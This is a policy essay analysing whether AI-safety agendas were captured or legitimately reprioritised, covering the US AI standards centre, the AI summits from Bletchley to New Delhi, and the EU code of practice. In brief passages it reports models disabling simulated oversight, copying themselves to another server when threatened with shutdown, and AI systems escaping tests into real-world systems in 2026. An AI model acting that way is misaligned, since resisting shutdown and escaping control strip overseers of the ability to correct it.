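On the available evidence, ministers displaced the institute's work on bias for reasons they published but didn't support very well. Nobody has shown that Washington or the companies caused this.

### The American change of 2025

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would negotiate voluntary agreements with AI developers and focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

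It also got several tasks that have little to do with safety. It was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

| Subject | Kyle, February 2025 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Main focus | Main focus |
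| Loss of control | A future risk that Britain can't ignore | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Left to other programmes | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team on criminal misuse | Not mentioned |
| AI companies | Partners in testing | Partners in testing, with the centre as their main contact |
| Other countries | Test all models and share research with allies | Test foreign models and oppose foreign regulation |

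The United States kept part of its work on catastrophic risk. Lutnick wanted the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in systems made by America's adversaries, where the worry is that a foreign government has planted it.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" doesn't in itself exclude loss of control. A tester can demonstrate that a model is able to help with a biological attack before any attack happens, and researchers had similarly shown in laboratory experiments that models sometimes disable simulated oversight. Lutnick didn't include loss of control in his list of examples, but he introduced the list with "such as", which left room to add it. A centre that took "demonstrable risks" seriously would have had strong reason to add it after the summer of 2026, when AI systems broke out of tests and into real-world systems.

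Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie, who quotes Carson in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, adds that the government began evaluating frontier AI under the first Trump administration and that the president's proposed budget would maintain funding for AI research. Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

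They could both be partly right. A year later the centre was still publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, so testing had continued, as Carson expected. But opposing foreign regulation did not continue the mission of understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI, and could even conflict with it, for example if another country proposed compulsory tests that the centre's own experts thought useful.

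### Secrecy and White House control in 2026

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites Reuters. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since also served as the centre's acting director.

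In June, Hsiao relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing its reports on the capabilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped.

Meanwhile, the administration was working on a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government powerful new models before releasing them. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc"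 strategy while technology companies pitched ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

Five weeks later, the framework still wasn't public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

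The White House also took more direct control of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

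In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

These events changed who controls the centre's work and who gets to read it, but they don't show that the centre dropped any particular risk. Its testers could be studying the same dangers as before, or could have returned to studying loss of control, without anyone outside government knowing.

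### What the names prove

By then the centre had a third name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so the new name might suggest that the centre now works on the risks of losing control of one.

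The new name is almost no evidence about whether the centre's priorities changed. The order applied to every federal department and agency, so the centre would have been renamed either way, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) illustrates how little the change of term may mean. NIST first posted this web page in 2017 and had retitled it by the day after the order, but the page still listed the agency's AI Risk Management Framework under the old name.

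Trump explained his preference for the term "superintelligence" by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super." *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still saying "AI" in December, though they may only have been slow to update their websites.

The 2025 names are slightly better evidence, because ministers chose them for these particular institutes. But a government that wanted to end safety work would probably drop the word "safety", and one that wanted to protect that work from hostile colleagues might drop it too. If, for illustration, the first would do so 80% of the time and the second 60%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise the probability of a real change from 50% to only 57%.

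A name might still affect an agenda later, for example by influencing who applies for jobs. Someone who studies discrimination may not think of applying to a "security" institute. To detect this, we would need to know whom the institutes hired.

### Did the AI industry capture the American centre?

Lutnick's plan gave companies much of what they could have wanted, including voluntary standards, a friendly office to contact and help against foreign rules. In 2026, companies privately discussed the testing framework with the White House. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how his administration would check compliance.

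As with any regulation, though, knowing who gained doesn't show who caused it. The administration may simply have believed in lighter regulation, like the business-friendly governments in Gordon and Hafer's study of mine safety. A company's request for these exact tasks, made before June 2025 in words that Lutnick then used, would be much stronger evidence of capture.

Some later decisions are also hard to explain if companies were in control. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Few companies want the government to choose their customers. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but this is weaker evidence against capture, because a company might hope that voluntary tests by a well-funded federal centre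 would keep stricter laws away.

New evidence about risk explains the events of 2026 better than those of 2025. In 2025, Lutnick gave censorship and regulation as his reasons and cited no new finding about cyberattacks or biological weapons. By September 2026, the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models after a series of incidents, and Politico reported that it wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. That is a real reason for closer control, but the halt to public reports was in the news by 10 June, so incidents later in the summer can't have caused it.

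Security could also justify some of the secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities might help criminals. It is a weaker reason for hiding the whole framework, because criminals would learn little from knowing which companies had agreed to testing, how long the government had to complete it, or what would happen if a model failed. Secrecy is only modest evidence of capture, since an administration would want to hide these points if it had given in to companies on them, but also if it just disliked criticism.

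The text of the framework and its earlier drafts would be better evidence. The case for industry capture would be much stronger if officials had proposed strict tests and then weakened them at a company's request without a technical reason, and weaker if the final tests were stricter than the companies had wanted.

### Can an elected government capture its own institute?

Labour won a general election in July 2024 and Trump won the presidency that November, so both governments were entitled to give their institutes new instructions. An institute that follows lawful instructions from its own government isn't captured by that government. Critics who allege capture have to show that someone without a mandate was behind the instructions, most plausibly the US government in the British case and the AI industry in the American one.

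But a government can have the right to make a decision without having a good reason for it. Kyle and Lutnick didn't claim that voters had asked for these changes. If elections are too imprecise to settle such details, as Staszewski argues, governments need to justify their choices in some other way.

Kyle came closer to doing this. He gave Parliament reasons that others could check and criticise, and he said where the work on bias would go, so Birtwistle could object that the alternative wasn't good enough. The decision may have been a mistake, but on the evidence so far it looks more like legitimate reprioritization than agenda capture. Lutnick also announced his plan openly, though he relied more on accusations of censorship than on evidence about which risks mattered.

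The events of 2026 are harder to defend by pointing to an election, because voters can't judge a testing framework they aren't allowed to read. Congress has an electoral mandate too, and some of its members wanted to know why the reports had stopped. If Congress obtained the centre's unpublished findings, it could compare them with what the White House told the public and see whether officials had overruled the testers.

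## Why did the international AI summits move from safety to development and access?

Kyle and Lutnick could say that voters had put their governments in charge, but an international summit has no voters or statute, so its host can set the agenda fairly freely. Britain convened the first AI summit specifically to work on the safe development of frontier AI, according to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the word "safety". The official texts show when each part of this change happened, but not the reasons for it.

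### What the governments signed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They also listed bias, privacy and deceptive content, called all these issues "critically important", and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But they set out a programme of work only for frontier risk.

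At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten rich countries and the EU made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which went into more detail about catastrophic risk than anyone had at Bletchley. It covers models that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers reduced them, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. China attended the ministers' meetings but didn't join the agreement,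 according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The Paris text of February 2025 is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025). It covers access, jobs, energy, human rights and market concentration, but not catastrophic risk or the thresholds. The signatories praised the first two summits and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The French president's office listed 57 countries as signatories, naming Estonia twice, and a later copy from the AI Action Summit (2025) adds Cambodia.

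The declaration from the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has seven themes, mostly about spreading and using AI. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration doesn't mention frontier models, bias, privacy or human rights. An early list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and later counts are slightly higher.

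| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Countries (plus the EU) | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 87 |
| Catastrophic risk | Main focus | Weapons and loss of control, with thresholds to follow | None | None |
| Present harms | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Privacy, environmental footprint | Jobs, rights, energy, information integrity | Energy and retraining only |
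| Development and access | Help with capacity | One of three goals | First priority listed | Main focus |

### Which changes came when?

The texts show that the new topics, the lower priority given to catastrophic risk and the abandonment of promises came at different times, though critics of the later summits often treat them as a single event.

Governments were adding topics from the start. Development was already in the Bletchley declaration, and by Seoul it had equal status with safety. This didn't visibly reduce attention to catastrophic risk. The Seoul ministers gave safety six paragraphs, innovation four and inclusivity three, and their safety paragraphs were more specific than those from any other summit in the series. A summit can evidently discuss both access and loss of control, so the new topics don't explain why catastrophic risk later disappeared.

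Catastrophic risk lost its priority on the summit agenda between May 2024 and February 2025, while France was preparing the Paris summit. India's summit continued this change. The New Delhi declaration also dropped most present harms, so people who worry about discrimination have as much reason to complain about it as people who worry about extinction.

The thresholds are the clearest case of a weakened commitment. The Paris statement contains no proposals for thresholds and doesn't explain what happened to them. Newcomers weren't mainly responsible, because 21 of the 27 countries whose ministers had made the plan in Seoul also signed in Paris. But those countries hadn't promised much. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together", but the ministers wrote only of an "ambition" to develop proposals.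 They let a plan lapse, which is less serious than breaking an agreement.

The companies' earlier safety commitments formally remained in place. At Seoul, sixteen developers had agreed to define intolerable risks and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In Paris, governments only noted these commitments, a diplomatic response that eTrade for all describes as just short of ignoring them. In New Delhi, thirteen companies signed a different set of commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this a retreat from Seoul. The new commitments are milder, but they don't cancel the old ones. IAPS adds that several companies still hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised in 2024. Neither the Paris nor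 the New Delhi summit made them explain why.

### The case for capture

Both hosts openly sought investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser in New Delhi, told the news site Transformer that one goal was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world" (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*). India's electronics minister then said he expected over $200 billion of investment within two years, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of an Indian data centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru.

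The programme of the Paris summit is better evidence than the money. According to RUSI, participants who wanted to present safety frameworks or security threats had to do it in hotels around the city, and organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. RUSI also found that little of the summit dealt with present harms. If the hosts had moved away from catastrophic risk because they thought present harms were more urgent, those harms should have been prominent in the programme.

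Safety researchers were angry. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, said that the risks were serious and that "the summit missed this opportunity". The physicist Max Tegmark said that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. A year later his colleague Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the issue hadn't reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, also a safety researcher, was more hopeful and called it "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments at all. These statements are good evidence that catastrophic risk was displaced, but the speakers had no special knowledge of why the hosts displaced it.

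People on the other side of the old dispute also saw capture in New Delhi. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026)). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives came.

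But it isn't obvious who captured whom. The companies didn't all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Paris a "missed opportunity", according to Euronews (2025), and OpenAI's Sam Altman used the New Delhi summit to suggest an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. Such statements are easy to make, but they don't look like instructions to drop safety. Nor does a host capture its own summit merely by choosing the topics, since Britain did the same at Bletchley. Critics haven't produced evidence that a stronger partner influenced either host, for example by making an investment conditional on silence about thresholds.

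The United States is a more plausible candidate for having captured the agenda in New Delhi. It had refused to sign the declaration in Paris, and its delegation in India rejected global governance of AI, yet it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Indian working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India. In the declaration this became "Secure and Trusted AI". India also delayed the text by a day to gather more signatures. If American officials made the change of wording a condition of signing, that would be evidence that they used their power to shape the declaration. But the drafters may have made the change weeks earlier, perhaps because Britain and the United States had already renamed their AI safety institutes, and the successive drafts would show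 which explanation is right.

A simpler explanation is that large coalitions produce vague texts. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, writes that a large coalition usually comes "at the cost of incessant dilution of language". This explains some of the vagueness in New Delhi, but it doesn't fully explain the omission of catastrophic risk, since China and the United States had both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

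### The case for legitimate change

Three African countries took part in the Bletchley declaration, none took part in the Seoul leaders' declaration, and twelve are on the early New Delhi list. At the Paris summit, Guterres complained that most developing nations "find themselves left out in the cold", according to the United Nations. If people affected by an agenda may ask to reopen it, those countries had a good claim to be heard.

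They also had real interests to raise. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India lists questions the earlier summits had neglected, such as who controls the resources AI depends on and how the technology can reach the people existing products serve worst. She argues that development outcomes are "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation, not secondary concerns". Sharma welcomes the focus on spreading AI because he says a country's long-term economic gains come more from using a technology widely than from cutting-edge research. Some of this work had begun in Paris, where Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India and Chile were among nine founding members of a platform for AI in the public interest.

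Neither argument requires anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk, and several people from the global South asked for a larger role in that work. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that safety discussions hadn't included enough "global south expertise, global south realities". She and her partners planned to launch a research network on AI safety at the summit. Duddilla Sridhar Babu, a minister in the Indian state of Telangana, made a similar point about safety standards at a side event in New Delhi: "We are writing them here, in real time" (NewKerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*). These complaints about who took part at Bletchley are reasons to add members and topics, but not to drop the thresholds.

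The hosts did offer reasons for giving catastrophic risk less attention. Anne Bouverot, who led the French preparations, said before the Paris summit that there was no evidence yet that AI could escape human control. This was a reason on the merits, but it was overstated. Two months earlier, testers had reported that models threatened with shutdown in a fictional scenario tried to copy themselves to another server, which is some evidence, though not much. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true", which is a poor argument. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be a 98% chance of two years without one, so two quiet years barely distinguish a 1% risk from no risk.

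Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* defends the change more directly, arguing that speculative risks had always been a distraction. That argument leaves open whether present harms then got the attention. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International found no concrete commitments in New Delhi to stop harmful uses of AI, such as predictive policing and automated welfare decisions.

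Access didn't gain much in writing either. The New Delhi signatories "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on sharing AI resources. Governments had used nearly the same verb in Paris for the safety commitments. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself. Nolan observes that the declaration avoided the fact that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power and expertise. Developing countries would presumably have asked for more if they had taken over the summit for their own benefit, and the declaration reads more like a text that nobody had a reason to refuse.

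A summit of that size may have been the wrong place for the safety work. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked Transformer why a leading AI power would discuss a dangerous model's behaviour with countries that have no such models. She and her co-authors have proposed two tracks, with a small group for advanced AI and a broad one for the public interest. On that view, dropping catastrophic risk from the broad summit would be sensible if another forum had taken over the topic.

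### Where the safety work went

Some of the safety work continued outside the summits. The International AI Safety Report got a first update in October 2025, as the Atlantic Council noted, and a second edition in 2026. But it no longer had much of a place at the summits, so fewer ministers were likely to hear about it. During the New Delhi summit, supporters of the report met at the Canadian embassy to discuss it (Nolan (2026), in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*).

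Testing moved to a network of government institutes that leaders had proposed at the Seoul summit. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, without citing any finding that safety mattered less. It also stressed that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it.

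The network's new name proves little, as with the national institutes, and its membership did not change. The new description of its work matters more, because members can agree on how to measure whether a model could help build a weapon without agreeing on how much help is too much. The network has taken over the measurement but not the job of setting that limit, which the Seoul thresholds were supposed to do.

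The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, where developing countries have a much stronger position. They didn't ask either body to take on the thresholds. After New Delhi, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argued that the UN dialogue would have to pioneer the accountability mechanisms that India's declaration lacked. The summit governments had not arranged for it to do so.

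### Does the return of safety count against capture?

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to it in 2027, while Britain chairs the group. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

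Burnham's main reason was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and he suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the government's work and pensions department.

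Catastrophic risk is returning to the agenda even though those accused of capturing that agenda are still involved. The technology companies are richer than they were in 2025, and the American government still dislikes global rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the companies among the obstacles to the compact. The return therefore looks more like a response to events than a result of weaker pressure.

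France is a better test than Britain, though, because Britain never accepted the Paris agenda. In November 2026, under the same president, France launched the Paris Call, which built on the Seoul commitments that its own summit had only noted. Suppose France had an 80% chance of returning to safety after the incidents of summer 2026 if it had sincerely thought the evidence too thin in 2025. If it had mainly been courting investors, the chance might be 50%, because it still wants their money but some of the companies now support such calls. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which raises a 50% probability of sincerity to about 62%. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* predicted in 2025 that such a sweeping change of consensus wouldn't last, because such changes rarely do. If opinion about AI swings back whatever caused the shift, the ratio is closer to 1.

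Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp could read the same events as capture in the other direction. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his announcement, which mentions no meeting with trade unions or developing countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he will seek an international agreement before any dedicated British law. That order may suit the companies, although independent checks and incident-reporting duties that sound compulsory suit them less.

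The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If they include thresholds for severe risk, Britain will have revived the plan that lapsed in Paris. None of the four guardrails deals with computing power or neglected languages. Most of the countries on the New Delhi list have no seat of their own in the G20. Unless Britain consults these countries, they could lose their place on the agenda, much as they were left out of the first one.

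## How did the EU code of practice choose which AI risks companies must assess?

The European Union wrote its code of practice while the summits were giving catastrophic risk less attention, but the code kept it among the risks companies must assess. The first draft, in November 2024, also required companies to assess the risk that their most advanced models would cause large-scale discrimination. That isn't among the four risks they must assess under the final version of July 2025. Rights groups objected, as did politicians who had negotiated the EU's AI Act.

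### What the Act requires

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce any systemic risks it may pose.

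The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore covers fundamental rights, but it may exclude an old problem like biased hiring, which may not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

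The code gives companies a way to comply with these duties. They can refuse to sign it, but they still have to obey the Act. For each risk on the code's compulsory list, a signatory must describe how it might come about, test the model for it and estimate its size before putting the model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it.

### How the list changed

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, with comments from over 1,000 participants. They produced three drafts and a final text.

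| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Loss of control | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Manipulation | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Automated AI research | Assess | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
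| Large-scale discrimination | Assess | Assess | Optional list | Must consider |
| Privacy | May consider | Must consider | Optional list | Must consider |

In the European Commission's first draft, the drafters asked readers what should make a risk count as systemic. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out the drafters' own criteria, which were whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether the harm would be fast or irreversible, and whether a model's developer could assess it. Discrimination stayed on the list of risks companies must assess, with the example of models used in high-stakes automated decisions that illegally discriminate against large numbers of people.

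Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from that list to a group of other risks "for potential consideration", together with privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A signatory had to assess one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities.

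The final text partly reversed this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess risks from weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and the environment. They then decide which of these meet the Act's definition, and assess those.

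Suppose a new model tends to rank job applicants with foreign names lower. Under the December draft, its developer would have had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The final code requires the developer to consider discrimination, but if weaker models have the same bias, the developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and not assess it further. It must still assess the risk of loss of control, even if it thinks its model is harmless.

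### What the critics said

In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to the Commission and called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" (Fortune, 2025). The negotiators said that they had never intended to make these assessments optional. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, said that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary", according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). However, a court would give more weight to the Act's text than to the negotiators' account of what they intended.

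The most detailed criticism is the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Center argues that the drafters applied the Act's condition twice. A model has to be very advanced to fall under these rules, and then each of its risks has to be specific to what makes it advanced. An ordinary bias can do far more damage in a model that thousands of businesses build on, so the Center thinks reach should count as well as capability. It also points to the Act's preamble, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

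In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, civil society groups also warned that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had chosen, so nobody would check for the ones it had left out. The groups added that a company could refuse to tell businesses that build on its models about optional risks it hadn't selected.

These complaints establish that the third draft ranked rights lower than the second did, which anyone can confirm by comparing the wording. Birhane and colleagues cite a similar claim in their study of capture. But the complaints are mostly about what the code should contain, so we need other evidence to explain why the ranking changed.

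### The official reasons

The drafters based their choice mainly on the Act's definition. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called the condition about advanced capabilities its "core component". They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Treating that condition as central is a natural reading of the definition, and in EU law a preamble can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

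But the definition was the same in December 2024, when the drafters listed this condition among their tests and still required companies to assess discrimination. They may have read the condition more strictly after receiving 336 responses to the second draft, or after advice from the Commission's AI Office. The office had said in a note in the second draft that every company needed to interpret systemic risk in the same way, and that the list might belong in the office's own guidelines. In the third draft, the drafters wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to fit the condition, but they didn't explain why discrimination had met it three months earlier.

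A related reason is that developers may struggle to measure discrimination. The same model might treat people fairly as a writing assistant and unfairly when it sorts job applications, and its developer may not know who uses it for what. This concern is sensible, but the second draft's criteria included whether developers could assess each risk, and discrimination met that criterion. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research that found prejudice against African American English in the models themselves. Larger models could be more prejudiced even though they understood the dialect better, so this bias may grow with capability.

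The third draft's other reason was that existing laws dealt with some of the dropped risks better. It named the Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and two laws on online platforms and digital markets. The Center for Democracy & Technology went through them one by one:

- Most of the Act's rights protections apply to finished systems. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may have to manage the tool's risks, but it may be unable to fix a bias in the model.
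- Data protection law covers privacy, but regulators have left much of its application to AI models to case-by-case judgement.
- The platform law requires assessments of rights risks only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The digital markets law doesn't require rights assessments at all.

This reply is strong for bias that starts in the model, but weaker for bias that comes from how an employer uses a tool, because the employer and the toolmaker are better placed to act on it. A reasonable compromise would have required developers to run basic bias tests and pass on the results, and left the rest to other laws.

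### Did companies have special access?

Companies lobbied over the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, investigated the code with LobbyControl. According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, they concluded that firms including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting.

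The Commission's account partly supports this. The Commission offered developers dedicated workshops after the third draft and said the chairs also planned to invite civil society and other businesses to extra sessions (European Commission, 2025). Meeting developers separately can be innocent, since they know how their models work and would have to carry out the rules. However, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. That access came too late to explain what happened in March.

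The American government's best-known intervention probably did too. In late April, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. There may have been earlier pressure in private. *GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) reported that LobbyControl and the observatory had also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting, and had said that the Commission failed to respond to their concerns.

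Industry didn't think it was in charge. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticized "overly prescriptive" rules and said that members of civil society led the working groups.

### Companies or experts?

Two obvious influences could have shaped the choice of risks. Companies wanted fewer duties, and some of the experts may have thought catastrophic risk mattered most, as Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, has often argued in public. These influences should have changed the drafts in different ways.

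If companies drove the changes, the code should have become less demanding throughout, including on catastrophic risks. Much of it did. The third draft no longer required companies to reassess models every six months, monitor them after retirement or define their levels of risk on a common scale. It also required them to publish their safety frameworks and reports only where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The drafters gave reasons, such as avoiding unnecessary work, and some of these cuts may have been sensible. But experts who only wanted more attention to catastrophic risks would have had little reason to make them. The same draft also strengthened the requirement for independent outside assessment, which company influence explains less well.

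If the experts' priorities drove the changes, we would expect discrimination to have been demoted while weapons and loss of control stayed on the list, which is what happened. Loss of control stayed even though some companies disliked the choice of risks. The AI company Hugging Face, in its *EU AI Act* comments, objected to the compulsory list in both the first and third drafts and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns. The largest developers may have minded less, since many had already promised in Seoul to manage severe risks.

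Manipulation is a mixed case. The Disruptive Competition Project, an industry blog, argued that developers couldn't reasonably assess this risk unless the code tied it to a model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters kept manipulation on the list but removed a passage from the third draft that treated the risk as present unless a developer could rule it out beyond reasonable doubt. The final definition also puts more weight on models that significantly enhance persuasion.

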